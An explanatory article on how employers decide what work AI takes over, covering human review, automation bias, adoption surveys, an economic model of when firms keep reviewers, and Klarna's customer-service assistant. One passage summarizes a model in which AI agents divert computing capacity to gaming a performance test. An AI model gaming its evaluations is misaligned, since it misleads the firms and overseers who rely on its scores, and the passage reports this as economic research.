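# How employers and other deploying organizations decide what work AI takes over

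## Who decides what work is handed to AI

An organization that adopts artificial intelligence has to decide which tasks the software performs and what happens to the people who performed them before. One hospital may have a language model draft discharge letters that a doctor reads and signs, while another may send the letters out unread. Both hospitals can be using the same software, so someone at each seems to have chosen how to use it. It is an open question in AI governance whether organizations really make that choice or whether AI companies, lawmakers and competitors have in effect made it for them.

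### Terms, and the four decisions

A *developer* is a company that builds an AI model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A *provider*, under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is whoever places an AI system on the market under its own name. The provider is often the developer, but sometimes a software vendor whose product runs on someone else's model. A *deployer* is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer, bank, insurer or ministry. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or moving money, as well as producing text.

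A deployer makes four decisions:

1. which function to automate;
2. what the system may do unaided;
3. what share of its outputs a person reviews;
4. how many staff remain.

AI agents have made it much more important to decide whether software may act on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and a deployer can stop the software at any of these stages.

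A retailer with forty clerks and 2,000 refund requests a day might buy an agent that can read a request, look up the order and pay the customer. With a *human in the loop*, the agent proposes an answer to each request, and a clerk approves or rejects it before any money is paid. With a *human on the loop*, the agent pays by itself while a supervisor watches the payments and can stop them. With no human involved, nobody checks the agent's decisions, and a customer it wrongly refuses has to find somebody to complain to. The retailer can also combine these arrangements by letting the agent pay refunds under $50, having clerks approve the rest, and having somebody check one in twenty of the small refunds afterwards.

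Staffing cuts can undermine human review even when the policy still requires it. Suppose the retailer keeps a person approving every refund but cuts the forty clerks to four. Each clerk now has 500 approvals a day, which leaves a little under a minute for each in an eight-hour shift. The clerks will probably start clicking "approve" without adequately checking the machine's recommendation, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

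### The thesis

The claim that deployers are the real decision-makers is that firms with the same model end up with different human roles. If so, measures aimed at deployers, such as tax rules or liability for errors, can change what happens to human work even if developers change nothing.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that organizations vary in what they hand to AI. It draws on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, about how their organizations use generative AI, mostly in building software. A retail bank had a policy that a person must remain in the loop for every AI system. At a national government's digital platform, about 94 percent of development staff used generative AI daily. Agents there helped write requirements, code and tests and analyze legal documents, while people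 largely oversaw the work. The platform's lead described the setting as a "wild west" without real legislation, and his team had written its own rule that the model must never see citizens' raw personal data. Several safety-critical organizations, by contrast, limited AI to completing code inside components that people had designed.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The organizations used the same kind of technology, but not necessarily the same model. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional networks, and each interviewee described their own employer. The organizations also differed in how serious a mistake would be. A car maker aiming for one failure in a hundred million hours of driving has reasons for caution that a maker of office software lacks. Once those reasons are described, saying that the deployer decided may add little to the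 explanation.

Variation within a single organization is even harder to interpret. One company that modernizes old business software let agents reverse-engineer legacy systems autonomously but kept people in charge of high-stakes architectural decisions. Management chose this division of work, but its choice may reflect where the models stop being reliable.

The second half of the thesis also follows from the first only with an extra premise. A government can make use of the differences in human roles between firms only if those roles respond to incentives and last. A firm might keep its reviewers out of habit for two years and then drop them regardless of the tax code.

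### Developers, regulators and competitors

AI developers arguably decide what work is handed over, because they determine what the models can do. A retailer can't leave refunds to a model that gets many of them wrong. A development lead at an aviation software company told Bosch and colleagues about an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but a person has to check them all because nobody can tell which are wrong. Only a better model or a better way of validating its output removes that burden, and when a developer releases a better model, all its customers get it at once. Developers also set the price that the retailer compares with a clerk's wage, and they write contract terms that can forbid a use. Nearly everyone interviewed, from telecoms to defence, treated a human in the loop as the present default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as confidence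 grew. This fits that account, because a shared property of the models is a plausible reason for such different organizations to start in the same place and expect to move in the same direction.

A model's capability limits how much work an employer can hand to it, but the employer can choose to hand over less. A retailer whose model could handle every refund can still leave some to its clerks. Price and contract terms narrow the options further, but the retailer keeps considerable discretion, including over how many clerks to employ.

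The clearest single case of regulators deciding what AI does comes from defence. The defence architect in the same study said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions, and that this law, rather than any technical limit, kept people in the loop. He added that the law would change rapidly in an active conflict. Export-control rules also determined where his company could locate its AI infrastructure, which limited its choice of models. Safety standards determine what evidence car makers must produce. The bank set its human-in-the-loop policy under heavy regulatory expectations specific to banking, so the policy was not an entirely free choice. Bosch and colleagues found that regulated industries get their governance rules from outside, while software-services firms with no external regulator have to create their own.

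In some sectors, regulators decide what work is handed to AI, or come close to deciding it. This weakens the claim that deployers choose freely, because some of the variation between firms comes from differences in law. It is still consistent with the claim that measures aimed at deployers work, since a law requiring an arms maker to keep a person responsible is one of those measures.

The most serious alternative view is that competition leaves the deployer little real choice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those "willing to cede substantial control to AI systems", perhaps until they can no longer compete. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while human expertise takes years to train. Employers must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules, social contributions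 and income tax, and Kulveit and colleagues see few equivalents for AI. They call this a "regulatory vacuum", which is too strong a phrase for Europe, where the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment. Once managers expect to automate a job, they stop training people for it, which makes automation hard to avoid later.

If a retailer that handles refunds with four clerks undercuts one that uses forty, after some years only retailers with four clerks will be left. A manager at one of them could truthfully say that she had no choice.

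Kulveit and colleagues offer this as a forecast about increasingly capable systems, based on incentives rather than data on firms. The forecast also assumes that oversight costs a firm more than it saves. When a reviewer catches expensive mistakes, keeping her gives the firm a competitive advantage. Public bodies are another exception because no rival can take their customers, though they still have to meet budgets.

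### Why it matters who decides

*Structural risk* is harm that comes from how many separate decisions combine, rather than from a bad actor or a single malfunction. Kulveit and colleagues analyze one such risk in detail, which they call gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures now produce roughly what people want. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. They think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear. In the United States, around 60 percent of GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Firms mostly sell to people whom other firms pay. States also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues, following Charles Tilly, say this need pushed governments to build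 schools and extend political rights.

If AI replaces human labor, people have less leverage over both employers and governments. A strike has no force against an employer who does not need the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented. The effects also spread from one system to the next, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion in favor of more of it. Even if no AI system rebels, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly not even enough to secure their own survival.

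An obvious objection is that institutions have treated people abominably while depending completely on their labor. Kulveit and colleagues accept the history, but reply that dependence still limited how badly people could be treated, because systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, and that AI could remove this limit. That seems a fair reply, though it means that human labor protects against the very worst outcomes much more than it guarantees good ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, which is that several such scenarios assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI progress continues uninterrupted.

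If the argument is even partly right, the danger comes from many thousands of decisions like the retailer's. Governments could influence those decisions with incentives if deployers have real discretion. But if competition leaves them none, one firm's restraint achieves nothing, and only a rule that binds all its competitors at once would help. That rule would still apply to deployers. The problem is hardest when the competitors are in another country, where the rule doesn't apply.

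### How many organizations are deciding

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the tabulation in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. AI use grew faster than firms expected. Between 20 and 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

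Two changes of wording complicate the series. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so the lower figures from before then are not comparable with later ones (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". The next two surveys put AI use at 24.2 and 25.0 percent of firms. This flattening may mean little, because the share of firms unsure whether they used the technology jumped from 9.6 to 13.9 percent in the first of those surveys, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Firm size makes a bigger difference than these changes. Willison's averages for the period to early October put use at 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more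 employees and 21.1 percent among those with five to nine.

Many businesses use AI, but so far most use it in limited ways. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses answered it, roughly a tenth of those asked. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer, and 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced a small number.

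Employment has barely changed. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the same winter, 2.3 percent of firms told the Bureau that AI had increased their headcount over six months, 2.0 percent that it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent that it had made no difference. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 percent of firms used AI and nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

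These numbers are smaller than would be expected if competition were already forcing firms to cut staff, though they would also fit the early years of such a process. The regressions in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* are more informative about the thesis. Firms that had built AI into more of their functions, and invested more in operating it, were more likely to report job cuts. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to cuts after controlling for those two factors. This is a correlation, and firms already planning to shrink may be the ones that invest. Still, it links job losses to how an organization uses AI, and simply having the tools seems to matter less.

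Fewer figures are available on human approval. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports on a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries, in which 40 percent of organizations let AI decide or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent. At 23 percent, it was unclear who is responsible when a system causes a bad outcome, which suggests that some organizations have handed work to AI without anyone clearly deciding to.

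### What would count as evidence

The best test would compare two firms in the same trade and under the same law that give the same model similar work. If one kept its reviewers, the other did not, and both were still in business years later, that would be good evidence for the claim about different human roles. Such comparisons are rare, so the next best evidence is the timing of changes. If a firm brings staff back while its model stays the same or improves, the model alone did not determine its staffing. If a change in tax, liability or insurance alters how much firms review, with no change in the models, that supports the claim that measures aimed at deployers work.

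Each rival explanation implies a different pattern. If developers decide, human roles should shift at many firms within months of a new model, a price cut or a change in contract terms. If regulators decide, firms that answer to the same regulator should differ little. If competition decides, the differences between firms should shrink each year, as firms that kept more people than their competitors lose customers or make the same cuts. A reversal forced by a union or a court is evidence that the firm was not free to choose, but also that pressure on deployers works.

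## What human review costs a firm that ordered double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured progress by counting merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code, which other developers can inspect before somebody merges it into the main version. Every merged change counted equally, regardless of how thoroughly anyone had reviewed it or whether anyone had reviewed it at all.

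*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers this unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data include 802 developers, 196,212 pull requests, and logs of who used which AI coding tool and when. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

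Developers who took up AI early were already more productive than the rest, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would overstate the tools' effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output with her own earlier output. Developers started at different times and 113 never started, so the researchers could use those not yet using AI to estimate what would have happened without it. If a developer's output rises by half in the month she starts, while output among those not using AI rises by a tenth, only the growth beyond that tenth is attributed to AI. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

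By this method, AI use had raised a given developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Most of the gain came with accumulated use, and adoption itself added only about 12 percent. The size of the gain is uncertain because two stricter versions of the method gave a much smaller average effect, which in one of them was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes per developer both at least doubled, so the extra changes were not mostly routine upkeep. These figures don't measure how useful the added code was.

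He and his colleagues describe their result as an upper envelope, meaning that most firms should expect less. The company was young and keen on AI, and it didn't cap engineers' spending on tools. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. Much of its code was also recent. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12 percent and too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so an old bank with forty-year-old software should probably not plan on a doubling.

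### What happened to review

Pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of developers reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. AI tools went from reviewing about 19 percent of changes to reviewing 84 percent.

Of every 100 changes in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in the earlier period, of which people reviewed about 211 and skipped about 99. The number of changes people reviewed more than doubled, but the number they skipped rose ninefold.

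The remaining human review also became thinner. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It is natural to suspect automation bias when reviewers' load doubles and they write no more comments, although some silent approvals follow a careful reading.

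The quality measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose by two thirds. *Reverts*, which undo an earlier change, became slightly less common as a share of the total. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within two weeks of merging such a change, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly the same margin. The developers therefore seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

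Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares commits (saved code changes) by AI agents and by people in the same projects. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32 percent less often than human ones, but reverted those by another agent, OpenHands, 34 percent more often. A flat revert rate at a company that mostly uses Claude Code may therefore not hold at one that uses another agent. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a 2025 study by DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, linked AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery. That study was observational, so AI may not have caused the instability.

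Reverts also reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices quickly. Code that works today but nobody understands can become expensive two years later, outside the study period. He and his colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

The company seems to have caused much of the change in review. It set the target and paid for the tools, and late in the period it began letting AI review and automatically approve some changes. Individual reviewers also contributed by approving more changes without comment. AI developers may have contributed too, since Anthropic released three generations of its models during the study. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of those releases on output from that of the company's growing use of AI. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

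### From code written to software shipped

If people still have to check and release the code AI writes, AI should increase the amount of finished software much less than the amount of code written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because a developer from the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

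Tools that complete code as a person types raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30 percent. More new apps appeared across four app marketplaces combined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

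Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. If the elasticity were zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it were high, either could replace the other. At 0.25, a large increase in code adds little to final output without more people to check and ship it, and even unlimited free code would raise final output by only a finite amount.

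The software company got around this bottleneck by letting many changes skip human review. Whether its customers received twice as much software is unknown, because He and colleagues had no release records. The two studies also cover different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues relied mainly on public code, could not observe large firms' internal software, and measured quality only indirectly. Still, their results show why a manager with an output target would examine the review stage closely.

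### When a firm gains from keeping a reviewer

Whether a firm profits from a human check depends on five quantities:

- *e*, the share of cases in which the AI makes an error;
- *d*, the share of those errors that a reviewer catches;
- *L*, the total loss from an error that nobody catches;
- *s*, the share of that loss that falls on the firm;
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one case.

In any one case, the chance that the AI errs and the reviewer catches the error is *e* × *d*. Each catch prevents a loss of *L*, so review saves *e·d·L* per case on average for everyone taken together. The firm's part of this saving is *e·d·s·L*. The firm therefore gains from keeping the reviewer only if

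*e·d·s·L* > *c*,

while society gains whenever *e·d·L* > *c*. The first inequality is the *review condition*. The two differ only in *s*, so a firm that bears the whole loss makes the right choice for everyone simply by looking after itself.

Suppose a boiler-repair company uses AI to book its engineers' visits. The numbers in this example are invented. The AI gets 2 percent of bookings wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors. Each uncaught error costs the company $100 for a wasted trip and costs the customer $300, because they take a day off work and still have no heating. The company bears 25 percent of the $400 loss. The reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends four minutes on each booking, so each review costs $2.

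Review saves 2% × 50% × $400 = $4 per booking and costs the company $2. The company gets only $1 of that saving, so it drops the reviewer. With 2,000 bookings a day, the company gains $2,000 a day by doing so, but its customers lose $6,000, for a net loss of $4,000 a day.

If the AI improves until it gets only 0.5 percent of bookings wrong, review still costs $2 per booking but saves only $1, counting the savings to everyone. Dropping the reviewer is then efficient, and a law requiring one would waste money.

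| AI's error rate | Review saves the company | Review saves everyone | Review costs | Company's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.50 | $10.00 | $2.00 | Keep | Keep |
| 2% | $1.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | Drop | Keep |
| 0.5% | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.00 | Drop | Drop |

With these costs, the company benefits from keeping a reviewer only while the AI's error rate is above 4 percent, but everyone together benefits as long as it is above 1 percent. As the AI steadily improves, the company lets its reviewer go when the rate falls below 4 percent, which is too early for everyone together. The same decision could be sensible a few years later, once the rate has fallen below 1 percent.

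Outsiders can change these quantities without altering the model. Liability law affects *s*, and taxes on wages affect *c*. The catch rate *d* depends on how much time and attention reviewers actually have, and a signed form is poor evidence of either.

The condition is a simplification. It treats every case as average, but a sensible firm would review large or unusual cases and let the rest through. It leaves out what reviewers learn from reading other people's work. It also assumes the firm knows *e* and *d*, though the software company had only rough signals of how many defects its reviewers missed.

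Suppose a nearly free AI check catches half of the booking errors before a person sees them. The error rate that reaches the reviewer falls from 2 to 1 percent, and her work now saves everyone $2 per booking, the same amount it costs. The software company's shift to automated review may have been reasonable for this reason. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. If the AI check misses the errors that the AI tends to make, the true error rate stays near 2 percent while the company believes it has halved.

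### Delay, and the reviewer's own incentives

The reviewer's wage is only part of *c*. Work also waits while she gets to it, and waiting costs money.

Waiting times rise much faster than workloads. A reviewer who needs four minutes per booking can handle fifteen an hour. If ten arrive each hour at random moments, the simplest textbook model of a queue gives an average of twelve minutes from arrival to approval. If fourteen arrive, which is 40 percent more, the average is an hour, or five times as long.

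Suppose each hour of delay costs the boiler company 50 cents per booking, because some customers call another firm. Review then costs $2.10 per booking at ten bookings an hour and $2.50 at fourteen. A company that bore 60 percent of the losses would save $2.40 per booking through review, so it would keep the reviewer at ten and drop her at fourteen. Counting everyone's losses, review would save $4 per booking, so she would still be worth keeping at fourteen. The company could hire a second reviewer, but that takes time, and the AI's output may double again before then.

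He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before volumes climbed, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered only because fewer changes waited for careful review.

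An employee who reviews every line carefully does the extra work, but most of the benefit goes to the firm and its customers. In the theoretical model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), paying workers for checking leads more of them to verify AI output and so reduces the cases in which delegation harms quality. But the firm has to be able to observe the checking, and a careful approval looks the same from the outside as a careless one. Better AI may make the problem worse, because a reviewer who finds one error in two hundred cases has little reason to read the next one closely. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

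### What a rival can do

At an error rate of 2 percent, a boiler company that keeps its reviewer because it cares about its customers spends $2 per booking on review to save itself $1. A rival that drops review has costs $1 lower per booking and can cut its price by up to that amount. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to drive out strict human oversight.

The pressure to drop review disappears when review saves more than it costs. If the company bore 60 percent of the losses and delays were negligible, a rival that dropped review would save $2 but lose $2.40 on each booking.

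Competition drives out a worthwhile check only when customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one. Review saves the boiler company's customers $3 per booking on average, so a customer who knew about it would pay $1 more. A household that books a repair once in five years can't tell the difference, but a business that has relied on the same software for years may notice more outages, even if it never learns who reviewed the code.

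### Models of excessive automation

Catalini and colleagues offer the published theory closest to the review condition. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on limited human time. When a task is cheap to automate but expensive to check, firms find it profitable to use AI unchecked, keeping the gains while others bear much of the risk. They expect the range of such tasks to grow. They also think the current human-in-the-loop arrangement is unstable, because firms that automate junior work stop training the people who could later check the AI's work.

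This argument depends on whether human time limits verification. Automated tests can check some software in seconds, and a way of checking that took less human time would shrink the dangerous area. The software company expanded automated review very quickly, but nobody yet knows how much those reviews catch.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar conclusion about competition through a different argument, in which workers are also customers. In an example with seven identical firms, each firm decides how many $100-a-day jobs to give to AI at $30 a day. Each job automated saves the firm $70. The displaced worker used to spend half of her income on these firms' products and replaces only 30 percent of the lost income elsewhere, so the seven firms together lose $35 in sales. The firm that automated the job bears only a seventh of that loss, $5.

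Each further job is harder to automate than the last. A firm acting alone continues until the extra difficulty costs it $65 a day, which is the $70 it saves minus its own $5 in lost sales. If the firms acted together, they would stop at $35. Acting separately, they automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their profits, and workers lose as well. Firms that foresee this still automate too much, because each does better by automating no matter what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits would leave the decision unchanged, since neither alters the gain from automating one more job. A tax on each automated job equal to the loss imposed on rivals, here $30, would correct the excess.

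The mathematics is sound given the assumptions, but the result depends heavily on some of them. The problem disappears if there is only one firm, because that firm bears the whole loss of sales. It also disappears if displaced workers fully replace their income, and it reverses if they find better-paid work, so that firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

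The share of their pay that workers spend on their own industry's products matters even more. A share of half is plausible only if the industry is a large part of the economy. A laid-off programmer buys very little business software. If she spent 1 percent of her income on it, the seven firms would lose 70 cents instead of $35, and they would automate almost exactly the amount that was best for them jointly. The rest of her lost spending would hurt supermarkets and landlords, which an agreement among software firms would not include.

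Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume in their basic model that AI and people produce the same output, so the AI makes no errors and there is nothing to review. Their argument is about jobs in general and adds a separate reason to expect too much automation. It would apply to reviewers as much as to other employees, even at a firm that bore the full cost of its mistakes.

Not every model implies that firms spend too little on checking. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to other ends, such as gaming a performance test. Owners can pay for verification that discourages this. If all firms verify more, more AI capacity goes into useful work, which raises demand for labor and therefore wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly offsets the effect of the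 checking. More verification by itself therefore need not make people better off, although Pinter finds that moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can. The result applies only loosely to a booking clerk, because the agents' objectives in the model include the firm's profits as well as their own scores, and verification means controls on an agent's behavior rather than a person reading its output. It still gives a reason not to assume that a practice that helps when one firm adopts it will help as much when all firms do.

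### What managers say they want

In these models, managers keep reviewers only when doing so is profitable. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers directly, using an experiment inside a regular survey of German firms. They contacted 11,748 firms in manufacturing and the information economy in mid-2026, and 1,435 took part. The questionnaires went to chief executives, and in an earlier round about 73 percent of respondents were chief executives or board members.

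Each manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. 730 managers were randomly assigned to read about standardized tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, and the other 705 to read about tasks that call for judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. Both groups then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone, and how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results.

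Managers who read about the complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a new employee, and they rated human review 0.15 points more important. This fits the review condition, since errors in complex work are likely to be more frequent and more costly. The difference in review ratings was small partly because they were already high, averaging 4.32 out of 5 for the simple, standardized tasks. Inexperience with AI doesn't fully explain the high ratings, since firms that used more kinds of AI rated review slightly higher, though that is only a correlation.

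So managers do not generally regard reviewers as a cost to eliminate as soon as they can. But managers can agree that review is important without committing to pay for it. Rost and Stephany did not ask how much they would pay, how many outputs they would have checked, or what they would do if a competitor stopped reviewing. A manager at the software company could have rated review five out of five while more and more changes went unreviewed. The sample also included many small firms, and only about one in eight of those contacted replied.

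The managers' hiring plans may matter more for review in the long run. Most expected AI to make no difference to hiring over the next two years, but 31 percent expected to hire fewer entry-level workers because of it, and only 5.5 percent expected to hire more. For experienced workers, the figures were 25 and 10 percent. Such cuts would hasten the shortage of reviewers that Catalini and colleagues fear. Once reviewers are scarce and expensive, even a manager who values human review may find that it costs more than it is worth.

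## Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in installments, changed course on replacing people with AI in 2025, but it kept automating customer service and recruited freelancers rather than taking back former staff. It is probably the best-known example of a firm that replaced people with AI and then regretted it, and as late as November 2026, International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) named it among companies taking workers back after AI had disappointed them.

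### The hiring freeze and the launch

Investors valued Klarna at $45.6 billion in 2021 and $6.7 billion in 2022, the year it laid off about 800 people. In 2023 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and late that year the company stopped hiring. In a 2024 interview, CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, he said the freeze began in October. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* dates it to December and reports that engineers were exempt.

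Klarna launched its customer-service assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, in early 2024. After a month, the company announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the announcement.

Klarna's customer-service agents had already been using an AI "co-pilot" that helped them work faster. The new assistant instead dealt with customers and resolved their problems by itself, though customers could still ask for a human.

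### Who the 700 agents were

Many people thought the announcement meant that Klarna had dismissed 700 employees. Klarna had laid off a similar number in 2022, which added to the confusion, and TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* explained that the two figures were unrelated.

Klarna employed no customer-service agents itself but bought their time from outside suppliers. Siemiatkowski told CBS that it now needed a little over 2,000 agents on average instead of 3,000. None of the people laid off in 2022 had been service agents, so the 700 were a reduction in the capacity Klarna bought. Siemiatkowski did not say whether the suppliers dismissed people or moved them to other clients. Investors evidently expected the suppliers to suffer, because shares in Teleperformance, a large call-center company, fell sharply after the announcement.

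Klarna expected the assistant to save $40 million in 2024, the difference between what it had budgeted for suppliers and what it now planned to pay them. Its accounts don't show whether it did. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, found in the prospectus for Klarna's public share offering that customer service and operations had cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger drop came before the assistant existed, so something else was clearly cutting these costs as well. Because the business was growing, the assistant may still have saved $40 million compared with what Klarna would otherwise have spent.

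### Why the workforce halved

Klarna's own workforce was shrinking at the same time. Banking Dive gives the year-end figures from the prospectus, and Klarna (2026) reported in its results for the fourth quarter of 2025 that headcount had fallen 49 percent since late 2022, which implies about 2,800 employees. Siemiatkowski says that roughly 20 percent of employees leave each year and that Klarna doesn't replace them. This is easy to check against the record:

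| End of year | Employees | If 20% left each year and nobody replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | 5,527 |
| 2023 | 4,352 | 4,422 |
| 2024 | 3,422 | 3,537 |
| 2025 | about 2,800 | 2,830 |

The fit is close enough that attrition could explain nearly all of the decline. This explanation is least certain for 2023, because the hiring freeze began only late that year. Klarna must have hired very little before then, or lost more than a fifth of its staff.

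Some departures may also have been less voluntary than "attrition" suggests. Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support* summarizes a press report from shortly before the share sale, in which three unnamed employees said Klarna had been telling staff their roles were no longer required and redirecting them to customer support. Accounts that begin earlier in 2022 include the layoffs and show a larger fall in headcount. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, for example, starts from around 7,000 employees.

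Klarna told investors in its prospectus that it had reduced headcount by "leveraging AI". The customer-service assistant can't have been responsible for much of this. More than 1,100 of the roughly 2,700 jobs were gone before it launched, and the agents whose work it took over were never in the headcount. Other uses of AI may have helped Klarna manage without replacing people who left, but the company had lost 85 percent of its valuation and had reasons to stop hiring anyway.

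### How good the service was

At launch, Klarna said its own measurements showed that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven.

The satisfaction scores are hard to compare because the assistant and the human agents probably handled different questions. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and human agents satisfy 90 percent of customers with easy questions and 60 percent of those with hard ones, for an average of 75 percent. An assistant that takes only easy questions and satisfies 75 percent of those customers would be "on par" with the human average but worse than human agents at answering easy questions. Easy questions also take less time, which would make the assistant look faster.

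The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence, since customers whose problems are unsolved will often write again. But some give up instead, and Klarna's self-service was weak to begin with. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski later admitted Klarna was "not necessarily the best company in the world" at phone menus and lists of frequently asked questions. A decent help page might have removed some of the same inquiries.

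Siemiatkowski told CBS that his key metric was whether the assistant made fewer mistakes on average than people, but he gave no error rate for either. In the one outside test on record, the technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming", according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). The assistant recited Klarna's documents accurately, invented nothing, and quickly passed him to a person. He called it basically a filter in front of customer support. This was only one person's trial, but it suggests that the assistant's main weakness was how little it could do.

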